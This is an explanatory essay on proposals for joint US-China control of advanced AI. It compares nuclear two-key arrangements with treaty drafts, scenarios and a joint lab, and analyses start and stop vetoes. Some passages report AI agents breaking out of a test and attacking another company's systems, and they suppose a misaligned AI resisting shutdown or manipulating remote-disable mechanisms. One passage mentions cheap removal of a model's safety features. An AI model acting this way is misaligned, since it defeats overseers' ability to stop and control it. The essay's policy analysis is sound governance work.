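# Joint Control of Advanced AI by Rival States: The Two-Key Analogy and the Limits of Nuclear Arms Control

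## What joint control means and what the two keys stand for

Under joint control of advanced AI, two or more states must consent to specified actions, such as training a new AI model or running an existing one. Such control has only been proposed so far, mostly for the United States and China. The proposals take their central image from nuclear weapons that launch only when two people turn two keys, and much of their method from the treaties by which Washington and Moscow limited their arsenals.

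### Why rivals might want it

The proposals respond to a race between states to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers for a state in this race: its rival gets there first, the race sets off a war, or humans lose control of what they have built. Superintelligence would probably come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people. It would perhaps come soon after, since AI that can do AI research could help to build its own successor. A state that had such AI a few months before its rival might gain a lead that the rival could never close. Nobody knows whether it would, but the possibility gives each government a reason to hurry.

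The danger of war comes partly from the difficulty of measuring AI capability. Intelligence analysts can't count it the way they count planes and missiles, and Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could enter a crisis each believing it had a good chance of winning. A government might also be quick to attack because it feared that the other side's AI would soon locate its submarines and mobile launchers. The same paper gives reasons to doubt that the rivalry would lead to war. Both leading AI states have nuclear weapons, which makes it extremely risky for either to attack the other's data centres, and leaders may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

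Loss of control has no counterpart in earlier arms races. A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. Current training methods could produce one because they reward a system's behaviour while its reasons stay largely unknown, and many different aims can lead to the same good behaviour in training. A superintelligent system with almost any unintended aim would have an incentive to resist shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from achieving that aim. How likely this is remains controversial. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be extremely confident either way.

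States that fear advanced AI have reason to slow its development, but fear of a rival gives them reason to speed up. Slowing down alone gains a state little time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In an essay quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Alex Capri, a lecturer at the National University of Singapore, calls this a prisoner's dilemma in which restraint would make both countries safer, yet each accelerates for fear of falling victim to the other. Joint control offers a way out by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's.

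That works best if both governments hold both fears, and the evidence that they do is thin. Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI in June 2026, CBS News reports. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in a state-run newspaper, reports Chinese experts' view that no winner of the race could escape its risks. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, thinks China's leaders do not see AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Their companies are short of computing power, so a runaway feedback loop seems distant to them, and they worry more that AI could spark a mass movement against the Communist Party. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI as a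 "sick conspiracy". These views affect what each side would sign, because a government that fears only its rival will accept a lock on its own AI only in exchange for one on the rival's, while a government that also fears the machine has its own reason to accept the lock.

### How a model is made and run

What a lock achieves depends on which step in the life of an AI model it holds shut.

A model consists mainly of weights, a long list of numbers. During training, specialized chips in a data centre run huge amounts of data through the model and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Engineers do not write the resulting behaviour as code. Scher and colleagues put the number of weights in modern systems at hundreds of billions to trillions. Nobody can tell with certainty from the weights why a model made a particular choice, or adjust them by hand to give it a particular goal.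 Two governments therefore could not settle a dispute over whether a model is safe by reading its weights.

The processing capacity that all this takes is called compute. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Work at the frontier needs thousands of specialized chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31 million for a thousand. Because the chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, they are the natural candidate for the lock. But algorithms and data keep improving, so the same number of FLOP yields a more capable model each year, and a limit that looks strict when diplomats sign it will later allow more capable models.

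When training ends, the weights are a file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model (engineers call this inference), and can run many copies at once on different tasks. Unlike a warhead, weights can be stolen by copying, which leaves the owner's file in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

A lock on the chips can stop models from being trained or run, but only on the chips it covers. A lock on training runs alone prevents new models, but existing ones can still run and could do research towards the next generation. A lock on a model's weights fails once an unlocked copy gets out. States could also try to lock particular uses, such as by letting a model answer ordinary questions but forbidding it to do AI research, but someone would have to be able to tell the two apart. Better algorithms can also come from researchers who never start a large training run, so Scher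 and colleagues want to restrict some research as well as compute.

### Who holds the keys

"Two keys" is equally loose. It can refer to two officers of one state, two allied states or two rival states, and the danger is different in each case.

In the familiar case, two officers hold the keys. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a Two-Person Concept to prevent a lone individual from performing an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure on a nuclear weapon. It requires "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. If someone alone in such a zone has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, that is a violation even if no tampering occurs. Each member of the pair must also understand the work well enough to detect a wrong act promptly.

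Hardware helps enforce the rule. In American missile silos, the two keys are too far apart for one person to turn both, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) allows critical components to be stored with two padlocks on every entrance, provided that no one person can open both.

This two-person rule guards against a rogue or careless officer, but it does not restrain the leader who gives the order, because the two officers in a silo have no part in that decision. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, a single head of state holds the authority to order nuclear use in practically every nuclear-armed state. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that no one else in Washington has a formal veto over the president's order.

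During the Cold War, the United States and some of its allies also divided control of certain weapons between their governments. The National Security Archive (2005) describes the dual-key arrangement for the Thor missiles that Britain agreed to host in 1958 as "designed to prevent unilateral action". British leaders feared that Washington might launch a nuclear attack from their soil without asking them, and that the retaliation would fall on Britain.

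A physical key is a stronger guarantee than a promise. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Quebec during the Second World War that neither country would launch a nuclear attack without the other's consent, but the agreement did not survive the American atomic energy law of 1946. Britain later obtained a commitment that using the bombers at British bases would be a "joint decision", but this was subject to the circumstances at the time, and Britain never obtained a general veto. Lord Cledwyn of Penrhos was still pressing the distinction in 1984, when he asked a minister in the House of Lords to accept that there was a "very real and important difference between dual control and dual key" (Hansard, 1984). Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, finds that NATO allies have limited practical means to stop the United States from using the weapons it keeps in Europe.

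A two-person team drawn from two countries is not necessarily a dual-key arrangement. The US Air Force lets foreign nationals serve in two-person teams at allied bases, while Americans keep custody of the weapon until its authorized release. This is still a two-person rule, because the foreign member can stop a colleague from tampering with the weapon but does not give his government a say in whether it is used.

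The AI proposals would give the keys to two rivals, so that neither state could take a dangerous step without the other. They are meant to guard against a deliberate, fully authorised decision by the other government's top leaders, and ultimately against a machine that neither government can control. Much of what makes the older arrangements work is absent. Officers share a commander and a vetting programme, and allies share an enemy. Rivals have at most a fear in common, and each would suspect the other of keeping a second system without a lock. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised this objection in September 2026, and himself drew the contrast with the Soviet Union. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

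The National Security Archive lists US arrangements for sharing control over the use of weapons only with friendly governments, among them Britain, Canada and West Germany. A precedent with Moscow would help the proposals considerably, but the collection includes none. That does not rule one out, because the collection documents American dealings with London, not Moscow. Still, such an arrangement is hard to imagine, since American officials refused even Britain, their closest ally, a veto over any use of US nuclear forces, including those based there, on the ground that they might have to retaliate at once. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on weapons and ways to check them, while each kept full control over its own launch decisions.

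### A ladder of cooperation

Rivals can cooperate over AI without sharing control of it. The possible arrangements form a ladder, on which each rung asks a state to give up more freedom of action than the one below:

1. Each state notifies the other of dangerous incidents, for instance over a hotline like the one that US and Chinese experts recommend in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.
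2. Both states agree on a limit, and each enforces it at home.
3. Each state lets the other inspect whether it is keeping the limit.
4. A particular act, such as a training run above a certain size, goes ahead only if both states consent.
5. The two states own the chips and the models jointly, and decide together what to do with them.

Joint control begins at the fourth rung. Below it, the other state may hear of an act, protest against it or detect it, but its permission is not required. Joint ownership counts as joint control only if each owner's consent is necessary, which it is not if one partner can outvote the other or leave with a copy of the weights.

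The measures governments have actually taken lie near the bottom. The incident channel and dialogue that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 have no verification or enforcement, so War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on a small limit, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone would argue the opposite, yet the statement took more than a year to negotiate, according to Mint's *China and America must get serious about AI risk*.

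Inspection can be lopsided. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States owns about 80 per cent of all AI chips and China, afraid of an American intelligence explosion, threatens war. They agree that inspectors will mostly monitor the United States, to confirm that its AI development is moving slowly. China would learn a great deal from these inspections but would have no vote on any American training run.

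A single agreement can also combine several levels of control. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval from a coalition led by the United States and China for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and adds inspection throughout. The approval requirement comes closest to a two-key lock.

Some people who want more cooperation do not want joint control by rival states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls a joint American-Chinese project "neither feasible nor desirable". It argues instead for a joint project among the United States, its allies and Western companies, alongside institutions modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests to CBS News "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks at home for its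 own security, whatever the other does. This could start without trust between the two governments, but it would not give either any say over what the other builds.

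## Designs on paper: treaty drafts, scenarios and a joint laboratory

Four proposals describe specific arrangements for shared authority that governments could in principle set up. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects catastrophe from any superintelligence built with present methods, published a full treaty text in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* condensed the treaty's fifteen articles in May 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, is a year-by-year story about Plan A, the course of action the project recommends. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues for a laboratory that both countries would fund and use. A multi-sovereign deterrence plan would put most frontier compute under an international organization and give every member state some means of stopping dangerous work.

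A treaty, a story, an essay and a strategy paper are hard to compare directly, so the table lists answers to the same five questions for each.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Joint laboratory | Multi-sovereign plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which acts need both states' consent?** | Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; amendments; surprise inspections | Raising a common ceiling on AI capability | None specified | None specified |
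| **Who decides?** | A council of the United States and China, by consensus | Each government for its own firms; the two leaders bargain over disputes | Not specified | An international organization |
| **Who can halt alone?** | Either state's inspector, but only before a run starts | Either state, by destroying the other's new data centres | Not specified | The organization; in extreme cases, any member state |
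| **Who holds the chips and weights?** | Their present owners, under inspection | Companies, in data centres that the rival audits | The laboratory; each state gets its own version of the model and about half the chips for running it | The organization, for most frontier compute |
| **What happens on collapse?** | A year's notice, during which the others remove the leaver's capacity | Each side destroys the chips the other has added since the deal | Not specified | States fall back on their own means of disruption |
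| **Is it a two-key lock?** | Yes, for starting medium-sized runs | No, though the ceiling resembles one | No | No |

Only the draft treaty contains a two-key lock in the strict sense, and that lock covers one band of training runs. Nothing in that band can go ahead until both sides approve, so a worried government need only withhold its approval. Plan A and the multi-sovereign plan rely mainly on a kill switch, which lets work go ahead until a government stops it. Under Plan A, a government that does so destroys its rival's data centres and probably loses its own. It might accept that to prevent a disaster it was sure of, but would hardly do so over a training run that merely looked unwise.

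### A treaty with two signatures

Before a company can train a medium-sized model, one between the draft's two thresholds, its government must give the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's expert staff, access to the training code and data, along with an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present at the data centre, must then each approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or ask for changes. The rule applies throughout the coalition, so a French company would need both signatures even if France had no seat on the treaty's governing council.

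Larger runs are banned even if both inspectors would approve them. The Technical Body's Director-General can make exceptions for things such as medical technology or self-driving cars, but either superpower can veto an exception. Existing models may keep running. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had openly released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can now prevent people from using the released models, so they instead cap any further training of old models at 10²³ FLOP.

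The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General, sets the budget and approves amendments, all by consensus, so either member can veto a proposal. Other powerful states could join later, but each would add another veto, and the authors prefer to keep the council small so that the treaty can still change quickly.

A consensus rule suits decisions to start something dangerous much better than decisions to stop it, because disagreement blocks action. If an approved run begins to show worrying behaviour, the Technical Body can order a pause. But each council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pauses, so as worded it would let the government whose company is doing the training overrule the order. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, also needs the council's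 consensus. As long as the council has two members, China would have to vote for any inspection in China. The council may also arbitrate disputes, although its two members are the governments most likely to be in dispute. In an emergency the Director-General can tighten the compute limits at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both states accept it.

The draft gets around a blocked council by letting each power act on its own. The United States and China both continue to gather their own intelligence, and the Technical Body must share with them everything it learns about compliance. According to MIRI, a state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence can impose sanctions, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or once it has exhausted the alternatives, it can carry out a narrowly targeted cyber or military attack, which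 the council reviews for necessity and proportionality. So either state can ultimately halt a running project alone, but only by attacking it.

Companies would still own their chips, but any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s would have to be in a facility declared by its government, with inspectors on site. Moving chips would require fourteen days' notice and the Technical Body's approval. If inspectors could not determine what chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Developers would also keep their model weights, although the Technical Body could ask for copies of a model during and after a monitored run. If the Technical Body's duty to share information extends to those copies, each government could end up with the other side's models. Negotiators would have to settle this, since a company might rather abandon a model than hand it to a foreign rival.

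A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice. During that year, the council and the Technical Body can take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the departing state must cooperate. This is demanding, because a government that no longer wants the treaty must help dismantle its own means of competing. A government determined to race could simply refuse, and the others would have to fall back on sanctions and strikes. If the departing state were the United States or China, the treaty would also have to prevent it from vetoing the steps taken against it.

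One objection that Scher and colleagues answer is that their design leaves the chips in existence. Breakout time would be short, because a state that decided to cheat would already own most of what it needed. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reply that the world would then lose the benefits of the AI it already has, and that strong inspection, backed by the will to enforce, should be enough. To limit stockpiling, their design also lets the council cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year, and no country can sell chip-making machines to another without the consent of every council member.

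Another objection is to the ban on research. The authors agree that such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is unavoidable, and the figures support them if past trends continue. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that pace, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP, the size at which monitoring begins, would produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does now. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is thought to have cut the computing needed about sevenfold. If such progress continued, the two states would have to keep agreeing on lower limits.

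Critics might also fear what governments would do with centralized chips and lists of AI researchers. The authors concede that these powers invite authoritarian abuse, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they do not expect governments to adopt the treaty without taking smaller steps first. MIRI sketches a slower route in which the two states first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other before major training runs, and test verification together before accepting binding limits.

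### Plan A and the rival's kill switch

In the Plan A scenario, an American president realizes that he cannot control events while the AI race continues, so he offers China a deal. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal works. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models under their own government's rules, in data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, but a training run does not require a foreign inspector's signature. Both governments keep AI below a common capability ceiling, which they raise together. Other countries join as observers with little or no vote, in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

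In Plan A, the two states pause AI development in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the most gifted humans. They use that AI to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Around 2040, once they are very sure of the result, they give AI systems the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Joint control by the two governments is therefore temporary, and AI that both trust replaces it. The treaty by Scher and colleagues includes no such handover and might last for decades. Plan A moves faster because it expects any deal to break down eventually, and because a longer pause would give a hidden project more time to catch up.

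The common ceiling resembles a two-key lock because neither state is supposed to raise it alone, but nothing prevents either from doing so. If Beijing licensed a run above the ceiling, American auditors would see it, but it would still go ahead.

Under Plan A, Washington and Beijing would each have a kill switch for the data centres that the other has built since the deal began. New centres could also be built in third countries next to the rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then destroy the chips without bloodshed and without striking the owner's home territory, which the authors hope would avert a world war. Each side would know that the other would respond in kind, and Plan A calls the result mutually assured compute destruction. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes it as a version of mutual assured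 AI malfunction, an older idea that states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Canada and Mongolia would have to accept foreign data centres that a powerful neighbour was prepared to destroy.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why each side would deliberately expose its own investments to a rival. While the deal lasts, the world goes on building chips. If it collapses after some years, the race resumes with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute as when it stopped, so the leap to superintelligence would be far quicker and leave less time to notice mistakes. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. If it was 99 per cent likely to end in extinction, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if the risk was 10 per cent, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual,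 a failed deal could turn a fairly safe world into a very dangerous one. Destroying the new chips is meant to return both sides to roughly where they stood when they signed.

Losing the data centres would not return the two sides all the way to their starting point. Plan A requires laboratories to publish how they train their AI, so that researchers everywhere can check whether it is safe. People would still have that knowledge after the data centres were gone, and better methods would let them do more with the old chips. The plan includes measures to slow the improvement of algorithms, and how close the two sides came to their starting point would depend largely on how well those measures had worked.

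Most of the debate about the design concerns what happens before anyone tries to use the switch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, discusses an episode that the scenario sets in 2031. A Chinese company finds a promising way to make AI learn on the job. American regulators are alarmed because they judge a model's safety before it is deployed, and a model that learns on the job could gain new abilities afterwards. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and shout until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

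The critic complains that leaders would do this with no agreement at all. An agreement is supposed to narrow what the parties can fight about, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure does for tariffs. Plan A gives each state ways to find out what the other is doing and to destroy the other's data centres, but no procedure for settling a dispute before it comes to an attack. The critic doubts that this gap is an accident, because any tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give third countries a casting vote.

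Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better one. Even without a better structure, he argued, openness about research and a mutual threat to compute would greatly improve on the present. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why a government would sign. The critic answered by imagining an official in Beijing or Washington reading the terms. The official would see a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI, and a deal that gave a rival concrete power over the official's own economy. The rival might use that power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China could trigger the destruction of compute because its economy depended less on AI chips and would suffer less, or an unstable American president could do so on a whim.

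The critic also argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, while nothing comparable would show that an AI project had become dangerous. Governments would have to rely on experts who disagree, so each government could suspect that the other's alarm was a pretext.

Plan A could borrow the treaty's remedy and require both states to approve any new training method. In the 2031 episode, the American refusal would then have settled the matter without a telephone call. But the more cautious state would get its way every time, and so would a state that only pretended to be cautious because delay helped it to catch up. The rule would end the shouting but cause frequent deadlock.

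Some readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected to the plan's openness, arguing that it was dangerous to publish research at all because someone might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One of them proposed that security-cleared researchers work in secret, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter pointed out that if such a method were found, both governments would have it but the public would not, and each government could run it without the other's knowledge. Kokotajlo was open to tighter restrictions if the political will appeared, but worried that they would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI was safe.

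The other complaint is about surveillance. To check what the chips are doing, Plan A's inspectors would tap the cables and read the traffic as plain text, at a time when people would be using AI to help run businesses and political campaigns. The plan lets some AI services operate without recording what customers ask, but the same critique notes that it guarantees this for computing power equal to only 100,000 H100s worldwide, while allowing up to 100 billion H100-equivalents without that protection. Nothing forces the two governments to honour the guarantee, although the plan's other terms are strongly enforced. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing power had this protection, and that he expected worse surveillance if the race went on.

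No real government has tested these designs. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A credits each country with the strengths of both political systems, assuming that America can command industry as China does and that China will be as open to auditors as America is. Astral Codex Ten concedes that America makes only good choices in the story, but says that everyone else, including China, behaves as the authors think they really would. Friedman argues that the portrayal of China is unrealistic too. Semafor wrote that the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale". When its reporter asked whether a hopeful message about prosperity might sell AI safety better than fear had, Kokotajlo said that his team aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent.

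The scenario shows in unusual detail how the parts of its plan fit together, but it does not show that the plan would work. Xi's agreement to the ban in 2031 is an assumption, so the scenario offers no evidence to a reader who doubts that he would agree.

### A laboratory with two owners

Goldstein and Salib want to end the race without slowing AI down. They think arms control is the wrong template, because a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, while a country that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicines and inventions it would have produced. Unlike missiles, AI models cost almost nothing to copy, so the leading country could let its rival catch up at once by sharing its model. If both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

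A promise to share would be worthless, since either country could secretly build a better model and hand over the second best. The authors propose merging a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that both governments fund and that stays ahead of everyone else. It would train a single base model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The two states would also split the chips for running these models roughly equally, so whichever country had more would have to give up its lead. The authors call this split perhaps the most ambitious part of the plan.

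Goldstein and Salib propose joint ownership of the laboratory without joint control. They name no board or voting rule, and they don't say whether one government could stop a training run that the other wanted. They expect the laboratory to take more care over safety because neither country would fear falling behind, but that would not give a worried government a way to refuse a training run. If American staff thought the next model might escape human control and Chinese staff did not, the essay's proposal would give them no way to decide whether to train it.

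The essay does not fully solve the problem of cheating. A government could send its researchers to the joint laboratory, learn everything there, and add a few improvements of its own at a secret site. The laboratory would limit the cheater's lead over the honest partner but could not eliminate it. Goldstein and Salib argue that a secret competitor would struggle to overtake the laboratory, which would have the best people and the world's largest stock of chips. That holds only if both governments put most of their AI money into it, and each would have to check whether the other had done so. The essay also places no limit on private companies, so one of them could openly pull ahead and give its home country the better model.

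Goldstein and Salib also leave out what happens if the partnership ends. Each country would presumably leave with its own version of the model, its share of the chips and a staff who knew how to build the next one. The consequences would be less severe than if Plan A ended, because neither side would be far behind, but two fully equipped competitors would remain at the frontier with nothing to restrain them.

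### Many governments with an off-switch

The multi-sovereign deterrence plan is based on the concern that two states with equally capable AI would still compete over how quickly to let it run their factories and armies, and that the one that took more risks could pull ahead. The plan would therefore put an international organization in charge of most frontier compute, in a small number of secure facilities, where it would develop AI at a pace the members could adjust. At first, the organization would use a streamlined decision process modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries pooled their coal and steel industries after the Second World War under an authority that could make many decisions without asking every government.

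Neither Washington nor Beijing would therefore hold a key to starting a training run, though both would have brakes, as would every other member. The organization could cut off access to the chips and models it controlled. States would have their own graduated brakes, from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. The author wants separate sets of brakes because an organization that controlled most of the world's advanced AI might itself become tyrannical.

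If the organization broke up, its members would know where most of the frontier chips were and could still disable them. But each facility would be on some state's territory, and that state would be well placed to seize it. The off-switches would protect against this unless the host had already found a way to disconnect them.

The author criticizes other schemes because better algorithms and training spread over many sites could let a state develop dangerous AI undetected. Concentrating compute is supposed to reduce that risk, and it does for the chips that states hand over, since the organization would know how they were being used. But it does little about chips that a state keeps back, or about a method so efficient that it needs only a few chips. A government that feared either would have the same reason to hold some chips in reserve as it has under the other plans.

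It is also unclear what would justify pressing a switch. The author recommends that states announce in advance when they would intervene, and that European governments begin without waiting for the superpowers. But the author also wants the thresholds to be ambiguous as well as justifiable. Ambiguity discourages a rival from working close to the threshold, but it also leaves the organization's engineers unsure which training run might lose them a data centre. With many governments holding a switch, the most nervous government would in effect set the limit for all.

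## Logical analysis: what a two-key lock guarantees

A two-key lock guarantees that neither holder can perform a specified act alone and that either can prevent it. It does not guarantee that an act both holders approve is safe, or that a safe act will go ahead. It also does not restrict any other act.

The idea carries over easily to computers. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), perhaps the simplest example is a system that will not run until several users have entered their passwords. The paper describes two hypothetical institutes, Alpha and Beta. Alpha worries about the risks Beta might take, so it gives Beta some control over how Alpha uses a new technology and gets similar control over Beta's use in return. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) discuss dividing the "start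 switch" for risky training runs in this way, so that chips begin work only once every party has signed cryptographically. They call the proposal speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such signatures to the two-person rule for nuclear launches.

### Starting and stopping are opposites

The effect of a clause that requires both states' consent depends on what happens while they disagree. If a system may run only while both governments approve, either one can stop it by refusing, but if both must approve a shutdown, either one can keep it running. A government that wants to be able to stop its rival's AI therefore needs a veto over running it, and would lose that power under a rule that makes shutdown a joint decision.

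If the two governments disagree about a training run, a two-key lock keeps it from starting, which is what a worried government wants. But if each government approves only once, before the run starts, neither can use its key to stop the run when it begins to go wrong. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips whose operating rules expire after, for example, three months. The chips lock down unless the approving states sign again. If renewal needed every signature, a government could halt its rival's chips by declining to sign, though it might have to wait three months for the old permission to run out.

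Under a two-key lock, a model's weights stay where they are if the two states disagree about releasing it. The lock cannot undo a release, because nobody can recall a file that others have already copied.

A veto over modifications lets a government prevent a model from gaining a dangerous ability, but also lets it block the repair of a dangerous fault. Vetoes over changes to the rules have the same problem. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every approver must sign a stricter limit, the most risk-tolerant one in effect decides how strict the limits become. Requiring every approver to sign each training run instead gives the decision to the most cautious one. A treaty with both provisions would be strict about new projects, but its rules would be hard to tighten.

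A two-key rule does the most damage when it applies to shutdown. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) starts with the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press without permission. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he later died. Any of those riders could have pressed the button, and requiring two people to agree first would make such delays more likely. Stopping an escalator unnecessarily is also dangerous, because a stop without warning can injure the people on it.

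A legal right to stop an AI system is also of little use without the technical means. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of them. Where a stop would have been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. These figures depend on how two language models classified the incidents.

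The natural arrangement is to require both governments' approval to start a system and let either one stop it. This does not settle who may restart it, and if restarting needs both approvals, one government can turn a pause into a ban. Perez observes that existing provisions for stopping AI almost entirely omit how a system may resume, and describes a case from June 2026 that involved only one government. The United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It restored access in stages over the following weeks, after training a new safeguard against the weakness that had prompted the order. Two rival governments would have to agree in advance on what counted as a sufficient repair, or negotiate it while the system stood idle.

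### Five assumptions behind the missile analogy

The image of two keys is persuasive because five assumptions are roughly true of a missile in its silo:

1. No copy exists outside the lock.
2. The locked object does nothing by itself.
3. The act is a single event.
4. Each holder knows what it is approving.
5. Doing nothing is safe.

A thief cannot copy a missile. A state can build more missiles, but that takes a factory, and nobody expects a lock on one missile to secure the others. An AI model is much harder to confine. According to Aarne and Petrie, evading limits on training would require tampering with a large number of chips, while extracting a powerful model might require tampering with only one device. The thief could then alter the copy and run it on far less computing power than training took, and neither government's veto would have any effect on it. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers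 who used a single chip and $200 to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published.

A missile also stays in its silo until someone launches it. Stored model weights are just as passive, but a running model can act on its own. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company's systems without authorization. Perez warns that a sufficiently capable system could get around an attempt to interrupt it, and Sastry and colleagues write that a misaligned AI might manipulate the mechanism that lets people disable chips remotely. A lock on a running AI may therefore have to contain the AI as well as keep people out, which is all a launch lock has to do.

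The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the culmination of a process that involves many interdependent systems. That process ends in a launch that nobody can undo, and a lock on that step is enough to prevent it. AI development has no such final step. Developers train a model, adjust it, connect it to other software and run copies of it in many places, and the danger may enter at any of these stages. Stopping the model in one place may leave copies running elsewhere. Governments could require a new approval at every stage, but they would then have many more occasions to disagree.

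Officers who turn their keys know that they are launching a missile, but two governments that approve a training run know much less about what they are approving, because the model does not exist yet. To judge the run, they need details that the developer may regard as trade secrets, and Sastry and colleagues say that any such scheme would have to limit very carefully what veto holders learn. This is a serious difficulty between rivals, because the details that would let Beijing judge an American run might also help it copy the run. Approving a particular use of a model is no easier. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip can hardly determine whether it is controlling a drone, much less whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs.

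An unlaunched missile harms nobody directly, although a government that relies on nuclear deterrence may feel unsafe if it cannot launch in time. Whether an AI system can be switched off safely depends on what people use it for. If hospitals relied on a model that needed two approvals to keep running, patients could die if either party refused. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues in general, for this reason, against building AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback in which chips whose approvals have lapsed could still run small computations and perhaps models that the authorities had already found safe. They expect this to be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. Refusing a new training run is usually less dangerous than halting a service in use, but it is safe only if nobody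 is running a hidden project in the meantime.

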